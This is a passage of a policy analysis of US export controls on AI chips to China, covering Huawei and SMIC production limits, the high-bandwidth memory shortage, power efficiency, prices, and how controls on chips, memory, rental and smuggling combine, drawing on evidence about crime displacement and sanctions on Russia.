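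If an unknown designer orders a large processor from TSMC, the order stops unless the designer has the right status, the foundry can overcome the presumption, or BIS grants a licence. TSMC does not have to prove that Huawei is behind the order. This should make front companies harder to use, but it also affects honest designers. Holland & Knight notes that companies headquartered outside certain favoured countries and Taiwan cannot become "authorized". Israeli designers are among those excluded, and they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

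The rule will have little effect on dies made in China by SMIC, the country's leading foundry. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it makes fine patterns through repeated exposures with older machines. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips.

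Repeated exposures also make defects more likely, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random and half of SMIC's 400-square-millimetre dies work, about 32% of 665-square-millimetre dies would (0.5^(665 ÷ 400)). This probably explains why Huawei's new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, where the 910C had two of about 665. The 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, down from about three quarters for the 910C. Moving production to SMIC seems to have reduced the speed of each Huawei chip.

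SMIC's capacity limits Huawei less than the supply of memory does. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. Even if only three in ten worked, a million Ascend 950s would need about 48,000 wafers, less than one month's capacity. SMIC has other customers, but it could make many more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for.

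### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Before the controls of December 2024 took effect, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, according to Epoch AI. That was enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Huawei's production that year depends on four sources of memory. The last column of the table multiplies Epoch AI's chip counts by each chip's rated speed.

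| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM provide more than 40% of the computing power, and most of that HBM comes from a stock that Huawei cannot legally replenish. Chips with Chinese HBM provide about 14%. The 950PR avoids the HBM shortage by using memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the H100's. It processes long prompts well but generates answers slowly.

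Even the estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

Epoch AI's forecast relies on an estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even then, with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home would raise this to 11% and cost more than $40 billion. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with only Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

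These forecasts leave out chips like the 950PR, which Huawei could keep making. They also depend on CXMT's expansion, and CXMT has plenty of money to expand. Global Times reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times what it was a year earlier. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

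### More chips and more electricity

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks and has a rated speed equal to about 295 H100s. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack, and with B200s its rated speed equals about 180 H100s. Huawei therefore gets 1.6 times the rated speed from more than five times as many chips.

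The cost in electricity is visible in Epoch AI's estimates for whole sites. The figures below cover the computing equipment but not the cooling.

| Site or hardware | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, with Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, with Ascend 910Cs | 560 |
| Nvidia H100 servers | 690 |
| Google Omaha | 840 |

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the Ulanqab site's computing capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents, and ByteDance may own and use the chips there. Google's site needs about 60% as much power as Horinger for the same rated speed. The difference in practice is probably larger, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of the chips' speed unused.

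The next building at Horinger, expected in December 2026, should be about as efficient as the present ones, but the one after it may be less efficient. Epoch AI projects that this later building, due in early 2028, will add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt. This measure slightly understates the performance of the Ascend 950s planned for the building, which run twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, but there is no sign in it that Huawei is catching up in efficiency.

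Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, but a network that let all of them communicate at full speed at once would be too difficult to build. Neighbouring chips will have fast links, while data for distant chips will have to pass through shared connections that can become congested. This design suits models made of many small "experts", each of which can fit on a few chips, better than jobs in which every chip must communicate with every other.

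Extra electricity helps only if there are enough chips to use it. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the timing depends on how many Huawei can make. The order is half of Epoch AI's estimate of total 950DT production in 2026. The region has planned far more construction than its present supply of chips could fill. According to Trivium China, operating projects account for only 7.46% of the planned investment.

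### What has happened to the models

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese and open models trailed the leaders by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months.

A shortage of computing power alone would suggest a longer delay. Z.ai and MiniMax have roughly a tenth of OpenAI's compute. At the published rates of progress in training methods, a developer with that little compute relative to the leader would need seven months to two years to catch up. Chinese developers may be saving time by learning from published research and the outputs of American models, or their models may do better on tests than in ordinary use. They may also use a larger share of their compute to train their main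 models.

The chip shortage may have a larger effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Scarce chips could be part of the reason, but so could low prices and customers who are less willing to pay.

Developers and suppliers describe a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A Chinese developer might exaggerate that problem to excuse a weaker model. Xu's admission that Huawei cannot meet demand even in China is more persuasive, since Huawei would rather reassure customers that it can deliver.

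Huawei's Ascend chips have also been difficult to train on. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a run to finish. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Huawei's chip division says the software obstacles have shrunk over the past 18 months, and DeepSeek has released tools that make Ascends easier to use.

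### What prices can show

Prices indicate how badly buyers want more chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

At a price of $37,000, the Ascend 950DT loses much of its cost advantage. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the chip provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the higher price it provides about half as much, and the B300's advantage in 4-bit speed per dollar grows from 3.4 times to more than six times.

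The increase is due partly to the controls and partly to a worldwide shortage of HBM. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in a future flagship chip. The premium on smuggled Nvidia chips is a better measure of the controls' effect, since the same chips cost less outside China. Epoch AI says resellers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, although part of that markup compensates smugglers for their risk.

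Rental prices could provide another test. If renting an H100 for an hour cost much more in Shanghai than in Singapore, that would suggest the controls had made chips scarce in China. The price difference would probably understate the controls' effect, because a Chinese company that could rent in Singapore would not pay much more at home. Stricter limits on remote access should therefore widen the difference.

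### What would have happened without the controls

No one can compare these outcomes with what would have happened if China had had unrestricted access to chips. Without the controls, a four-month lag could have been two months, or Chinese models could have been ahead. The lag could also have been about the same if Chinese companies had used the extra computing power to serve more users.

Researchers have had more success with comparisons of chip supply. In the Institute for Progress's scenarios for 2026, the American advantage in new computing power falls from 31 times to about 4 times if China's share of Nvidia's sales returns to 26%, its level before the controls. On Epoch AI's newer figures, 26% of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 6 million H100-equivalents, twice ChinaTalk's total for all the computing power China had accumulated. Half that share would still give China about 3 million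 in one year.

That comparison is crude. Without the controls, American companies, which have increased their orders enormously, might have outbid Chinese buyers, and China might have made fewer chips of its own. But the difference is so large that the controls almost certainly reduced the number of chips in China. Estimating the effect on models would require knowing how Chinese laboratories would have used the extra chips.

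Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and Huawei used stockpiled high-bandwidth memory to keep producing chips into 2026. Models released in this period are therefore a poor test of strict controls. The effects should be clearer in 2027, unless the US approves large new sales or Huawei finds more foreign memory.

Beijing has also kept American chips out. ServerNews reports that Chinese officials began steering companies towards domestic chips after Washington restricted the H20, and continued while Nvidia waited for permission to sell the H200. Tom's Hardware cites Bernstein analysts who expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. They attribute this to American restrictions and to pressure on domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand.

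China's low imports since mid-2025 are thus partly its own choice. But the controls may have led to that choice, if officials concluded from the H20 ban that American supplies were unreliable. Xu makes this argument when he says Chinese chips are weaker than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed.

### Buying time or hastening independence

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the controls work and should stay. It says Huawei has virtually no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, and that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's. It also says that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The claim about a hundredfold increase fits Epoch AI's estimates only if Huawei is limited to Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's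 estimated advantage in 2026 is nearly 200-fold in that case, but about 25-fold with Huawei's other sources of memory.

ChinaTalk is less satisfied with the controls. It regards remote access as a loophole large enough to defeat the restrictions on the chips involved, and wants cloud companies to identify their customers. It estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up about half of China's computing power. This criticism is compatible with the think tank's view, since a control can reduce supply without cutting it off entirely.

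Nvidia's Jensen Huang fears that the controls will create a strong competitor. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that he has called the move towards Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America. Global Times says that tighter controls are accelerating China's drive for self-sufficiency. A Huawei executive claimed as early as 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. All of them have an interest in making these claims, because Nvidia wants to sell in China, while Huawei and the state press want the controls to look futile.

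Market share is their best evidence. IDC put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 34% in the first half of 2026, about half of Bernstein's figure for 2024. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance. More customers give Huawei more money and more engineers who can find faults in its software. But China is still short of chips, even though its own firms now supply a larger share of them.

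It is also unclear how much of this effort the controls caused. Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018, before the US blacklisted the company and four years before the chip controls, so it may well have wanted to replace Nvidia in China anyway. The controls probably did more to bring Huawei customers, because companies that preferred Nvidia's chips had to consider Huawei's.

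The supply of HBM over the next two years will help test whether the controls bought time. If Huawei's output stalls once the stockpile is gone, and Chinese models fall further behind as American clusters grow, that would suggest they did. Huang's warning would look much stronger if CXMT produced HBM in volume ahead of schedule and Chinese laboratories trained their leading models entirely on domestic chips. It would also look stronger if those laboratories stopped trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad. DeepSeek currently plans to use its 160,000 Ascend chips to answer users' requests, and has no plans to train models on them.

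## How controls on different resources combine

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted fast AI chips, then high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then the renting of chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the stated purpose of the last step was to ensure that the earlier restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". If evaders can always find another resource, each new control only changes how they evade. A more hopeful view is that the controls' effects compound, so three controls that each stop half of what gets past the others would together stop seven eighths of the total.

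The combined effect of controls on different resources depends on whether a developer can choose among several routes to computing power, must pass several checks on one route, or needs several inputs at once.

### Alternative routes

Suppose a Chinese developer wants 100 units of computing power and can't legally buy American chips. The numbers are invented, and a legal buyer outside China pays a price of 1.

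| Route | Price per unit | Most available | All routes open | Rental closed | Rental and smuggling closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 1.3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Rented chips | 1.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Domestic chips | 2.5 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total units** | | 150 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| **Total cost** | | | 152 | 202 | 150 |

The developer uses the cheapest routes first. When the government closes rental, the developer's costs rise by a third, but it still gets all 100 units. An official who looked only at quantity would conclude that the control had failed. When the government also closes smuggling, the developer has no substitute left and loses 40 units.

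The order in which the government closes the routes makes little difference. If it closed smuggling and left rental open, the developer would again get 100 units, for a total of 200. Either control alone removes nothing, but the two together remove 40 units. The three routes can supply 150 units in total, so the government can remove 50 units of that capacity before the developer gets less. The claim that another control merely moves evasion is therefore true only while the other routes have room.

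A developer with a fixed budget is affected sooner. If rental is closed and it has 152 to spend, it can buy 40 smuggled units for 52 and 40 domestic ones for 100, or 80 in all. A company as rich as ByteDance could probably pay a third more, but a start-up might not.

Most real controls narrow a route without closing it. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. If such a rule halved the example's rental supply to 25 units, the developer would still get its 100 units, at a cost of 177.

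China seems less able to substitute other resources than the invented developer. Huawei can't meet demand, and ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips are the country's largest source of computing power. An effective limit on renting should therefore reduce China's computing power almost at once, unless smuggling grows or Chinese companies spread their rentals over unlinked data centres. The two governments could also reopen legal chip sales. If Beijing let in the 879,000 chips that BIS has approved for sale, they could replace most of what Chinese companies rent.

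Controlling chips that can reach China through any of several countries is close to what economists who study security call a weakest-link problem. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the smallest effort anyone makes from those that depend on the total effort. Stricter inspections in Singapore achieve little if a smuggler can use another port, and smuggling moves to the country with the weakest enforcement.

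A government often can't tell which route is weakest until evaders start using it. This is a reason to monitor several routes and close each one as the trade moves there, so that honest companies aren't burdened on routes nobody abuses. The drawback is that closing routes this way takes time. The United States took four years between its first chip rule and its limit on renting.

### How easily one resource replaces another

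The routes in the example all supply the same thing. When two resources do different jobs, replacing one with the other is harder. Economists measure how readily a buyer does this with the elasticity of substitution. For small changes, and with the same final output:

elasticity of substitution = % change in the ratio of B to A used ÷ % change in the price of A relative to B

If a control makes A 10% more expensive relative to B, and buyers raise their ratio of B to A by 30% in response, the elasticity of substitution is 3. When the elasticity is high, a control on A mostly moves purchases to B. Buyers who need A and B in fixed proportions have an elasticity of zero, so they must pay the higher price or produce less.

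Training and inference compute are partial substitutes. If every tenfold cut in training compute required multiplying inference compute by the same fixed factor, the elasticity of substitution between them would be 1. But the gains from longer reasoning level off, so the elasticity falls towards zero as a developer relies more on inference.

The same thing happens when a developer spreads training over many sites and uses extra chips to make up for slow connections. In Rahman's simulation, moderately slower connections raise the cost by a modest factor, but very slow ones raise it sharply.

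Substitution usually gets easier with time. Huawei could not remove the HBM from its Ascend 910C, but it could design a new chip, the 950PR, around slower memory. A control can therefore be effective for one generation of chips and less effective for the next.

### Inputs that are all required

A given chip design needs logic dies and memory in fixed proportions. Suppose a manufacturer has enough dies for 1,000 chips but only enough memory for 400, so it can make 400 chips. Halving its supply of dies leaves output at 400, while halving its memory cuts output to 200. Halving both also cuts output to 200, so the effects of the two controls don't multiply.

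Huawei is in a similar position, because SMIC could make many more dies than Huawei has memory for. Tighter limits on dies would do little to its output this year, but they would still be useful in case Huawei finds more memory. If the manufacturer in the example found enough memory for 1,000 chips, a halved supply of dies would hold it to 500.

The best input to control is one that is scarce and hard to replace, but buyers may still have several ways of getting it. A Chinese chip designer can smuggle HBM or wait for CXMT to produce more. The US rule of December 2024 dealt with part of this problem by adding eight entries to the control list and revising eight others, covering HBM, chipmaking equipment and related software and technology, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Restricting foreign memory sends buyers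 to domestic suppliers, but the equipment controls make it harder for those suppliers to expand.

When one large supplier stays outside the controls, a buyer can still get restricted goods but may pay much more for them, as Russia did for machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows 50 kinds of goods that Western countries and their partners restricted after the invasion of Ukraine because the Russian military needs them. Computer-controlled machine tools and their components were the only category in which Russia increased its imports. By 2025 it was paying China almost four times what China's other customers paid.

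Some of that premium could reflect better or more specialised machines, and Risinger and Hilgenstock don't claim that the controls caused it. But they find that Russia has almost no alternative to Chinese machines and must accept the price. So a control on a required input raises costs if a willing supplier has enough to sell, and cuts production only if none does. CXMT could become such a supplier for HBM.

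### Several checks on one route

A smuggled server may have to get past the seller, a customs officer and an inspector. If two checks each catch half of illegal shipments, and passing one makes a shipment no more likely to pass the other, together they catch:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%

If both checks rely on the same document, a forgery that passes one also passes the other, so together they catch only 50%, and a third check of that document would not catch any more.

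The customer checks in the November 2026 rule have this weakness, because the chip supplier relies on the data centre's checks. If a customer hides its Chinese parent from the data centre, the supplier will probably read the same false ownership record. The supplier's review is more useful for catching a data centre that never checked its customers.

Evidence from Russia shows how much trade can take place under a false destination. The economists Chupilkin and Javorcik studied goods declared as exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan or the Kyrgyz Republic via Russia that never appeared in the destination's import records. These goods made up around half of the abnormal exports to the three countries in 2022 and 2023. An official who checked only the declared destination would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the exporter's records with the importer's exposed the gap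 because different people had compiled them.

Malaysia's plan to compare chip imports with electricity use is promising because the two records are independent. A smuggler can forge an end-user statement fairly easily, but the forgery doesn't change the metered electricity use. The six layers of verification proposed for rival states also need to be independent of each other, but some of them depend on the same secured computers.

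A smuggler's expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty, so doubling both makes it four times as large. If the chance is 10% and the penalty is four times the value of the shipment, the expected penalty is 40% of that value. In the invented example, smuggled chips sell for 30% above the legal price, so smuggling would lose money. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty would fall to 20%, and smuggling would be profitable again. BIS's head of enforcement has asked for penalties that start at four times the shipment's value, but these would not deter a reseller whom American courts can't reach.

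### When one control strengthens another

Some controls make evaders behave in ways that other controls can detect. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of discovering each secret computing site in a year, and finding one site is independent of finding any other. The chance of discovering at least one of n sites is:

1 − 0.99^n

The chance of discovery is 26% for 30 sites and 78% for 150. A rule that forces a developer to use 150 sites instead of 30 therefore triples the chance of discovery, even if the government hires no more inspectors. Rahman's proposed memory limit would increase the number of sites about fivefold, and it would also put more people in a position to report them.

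The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the chance of finding each site stays at 1%. Smaller sites draw less power and are easier to hide. If the chance fell to 0.2% when the developer moved from 30 sites to 150, the chance of finding at least one would still be 26%, and the government would have gained nothing from the dispersal.

The assumption that each site is discovered independently is also doubtful, because one developer would probably disguise all its sites in the same way. If that disguise either worked at every site or failed at every site, a developer with 150 sites would be no more likely to be discovered than a developer with one. Shared suppliers and bank accounts would, however, help investigators trace the remaining sites once they had found the first. The 78% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism but is a poor forecast.

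The US limit on renting could work in a similar way, because a Chinese company that splits a large order among ten data centres has to pass customer checks at all ten. But this helps only if each operator checks carefully and someone compares the results.

### How often evasion simply moves

Criminologists have studied this question for decades under the name *displacement*. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. They concluded that displacement was the exception and that, when it occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

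*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that the evaluations contained 572 tests, since many looked for several kinds of displacement. Crime moved in 26% of the tests. In 27%, crimes that the measure had not targeted also fell, an effect known as diffusion of benefits. These percentages count how often displacement appeared and do not measure how much crime moved.

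Switching from buying chips to renting them is closest to what criminologists call tactical displacement, in which offenders change their methods. Only 49 of the 572 tests looked for it, and 11 of those found it. The Center warns that researchers may miss displacement when offenders move to places without data or to offences that are harder to detect. Both warnings apply to chips rented through a company with hidden owners.

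Studies of extra policing in high-crime places are mostly encouraging. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies and found that the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there.

A large experiment in Bogotá, reported in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime mostly seemed to move to neighbouring streets, especially property crime. According to the paper's summary, the results probably rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2% to 3%, although there were signs that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. The researchers suggest that offenders with a lasting motive are more likely to move than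 those who act in passion.

Companies that want AI chips have a lasting motive and can hire lawyers to find another route, so Bogotá's thieves are a better comparison than the average offender in the 102 evaluations. But a thief can usually find another street with plenty to steal, while a company looking for 100,000 chips may find every other route already full.

Sanctions on Russia are a closer comparison because they involve companies and international trade. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records to compare goods that a country had banned with goods it had not. Russia's imports of the banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 62%, but its imports of the same products from all countries fell by only 27%. Evasion and new suppliers thus made up for about half of the loss. Nearly all the extra goods from friendly countries such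 as China and Turkey had been made elsewhere, particularly in the countries imposing the sanctions.

Russian companies that had depended on the banned goods lost 14% of their revenue relative to other companies, and they had not recovered by the end of 2023. Unrecorded imports could have filled more of the gap, but these losses suggest that they probably didn't fill all of it.

Egorov and colleagues found no fall in imports of critical weapons components, an important exception to the average. CEPII (2025), a French research institute, found that Russia's imports of the targeted products it examined had increased. The EU's share of them dropped from 76% in 2021 to 17% in 2023, while China's rose from 25% to more than 63%. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) found that countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods there. Their measure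 shows that evasion was widespread, but not how much of the lost supply it replaced.

Risinger and Hilgenstock are more optimistic, reporting that Russia's total imports of the 50 kinds of critical goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of goods, since Egorov and colleagues used a Ukrainian military intelligence list of weapons components. But Risinger and Hilgenstock also note that Hong Kong took over most of the trade in two important kinds of microchip, so Western-made chips may still have been reaching Russia by a longer route.

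AI chips share features with both groups of goods. Buyers want them as urgently as Russia wants missile parts, which makes full replacement of lost supply more likely. But a missile factory can keep running on small shipments of cheap components, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of expensive chips from very few manufacturers. It is therefore more plausible to start by assuming that buyers would replace about half the lost supply rather than all of it, though the Russian figure can't be applied directly to another market.

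Controls can also discourage trade they don't prohibit. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd attribute part of a similar effect in crime prevention to offenders' uncertainty about how far the extra risk extends. The banks that quickly reconsidered lending for rented Nvidia chips may be an example. So an unclear rule may stop more evasion than a precise one, but it also stops lawful business, and its effect may fade as companies learn where the limits are.

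### Where each control fits

The table assigns each control to the case that best describes it. The confidence ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each control.

| Control | Case | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | Alternative routes | High | Buyers can smuggle, rent or buy Chinese chips |
| Limit on remote access | Alternative routes | High | Renters can split their orders or buy chips |
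| Limits on HBM | Required input | High for now | Huawei's best chips need it, but Chinese supply may grow |
| Foundry rules on AI dies | Required input | Medium | Every chip needs dies, but SMIC can make some |
| Country licences and customer checks | Successive checks | High | One sale can face several, often using the same documents |
| Chip registry, location checks and power data | Successive checks | Medium | They use different evidence, but governments have barely tried them |
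| Rewards for informants | Successive checks | Medium | Employees know things that documents hide |
| Cluster limits on speed and memory | Required inputs | Medium | Training needs both, but developers can use more sites |
| Training-compute thresholds | Alternative routes | Medium | Developers can use inference, distillation or an existing model |
| Checks on workloads | Successive checks | Medium | Several can examine one job, but some share equipment |
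| Licences built into chips | Required input | Low | Older chips would work without one |
| Controls on model weights | Alternative routes | High | A rival can steal, distil or download a model |

Some controls fit more than one case. A licence requirement for Malaysia adds a check to sales there, but it also leads smugglers to move to countries without the requirement. BIS can extend it to other countries, which would leave them fewer alternatives.

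Training-compute thresholds are hard to classify because they attach duties to larger training runs without banning them. A developer that uses better algorithms and stays below 10^25 FLOP may only be trying to save money. The threshold resembles a ban only for a developer that wants to avoid those duties, and few would redesign a model just to stay below it unless the law banned larger runs.

The rating for licences built into chips could change the most. If every new chip needed a valid licence to run, the licence would be as necessary as memory. But owners of older chips could keep using them, and Huawei could sell chips without that requirement. The licence would become a required input only after the older chips had worn out or become too slow to matter, and only if Huawei still could not make enough chips to replace them.
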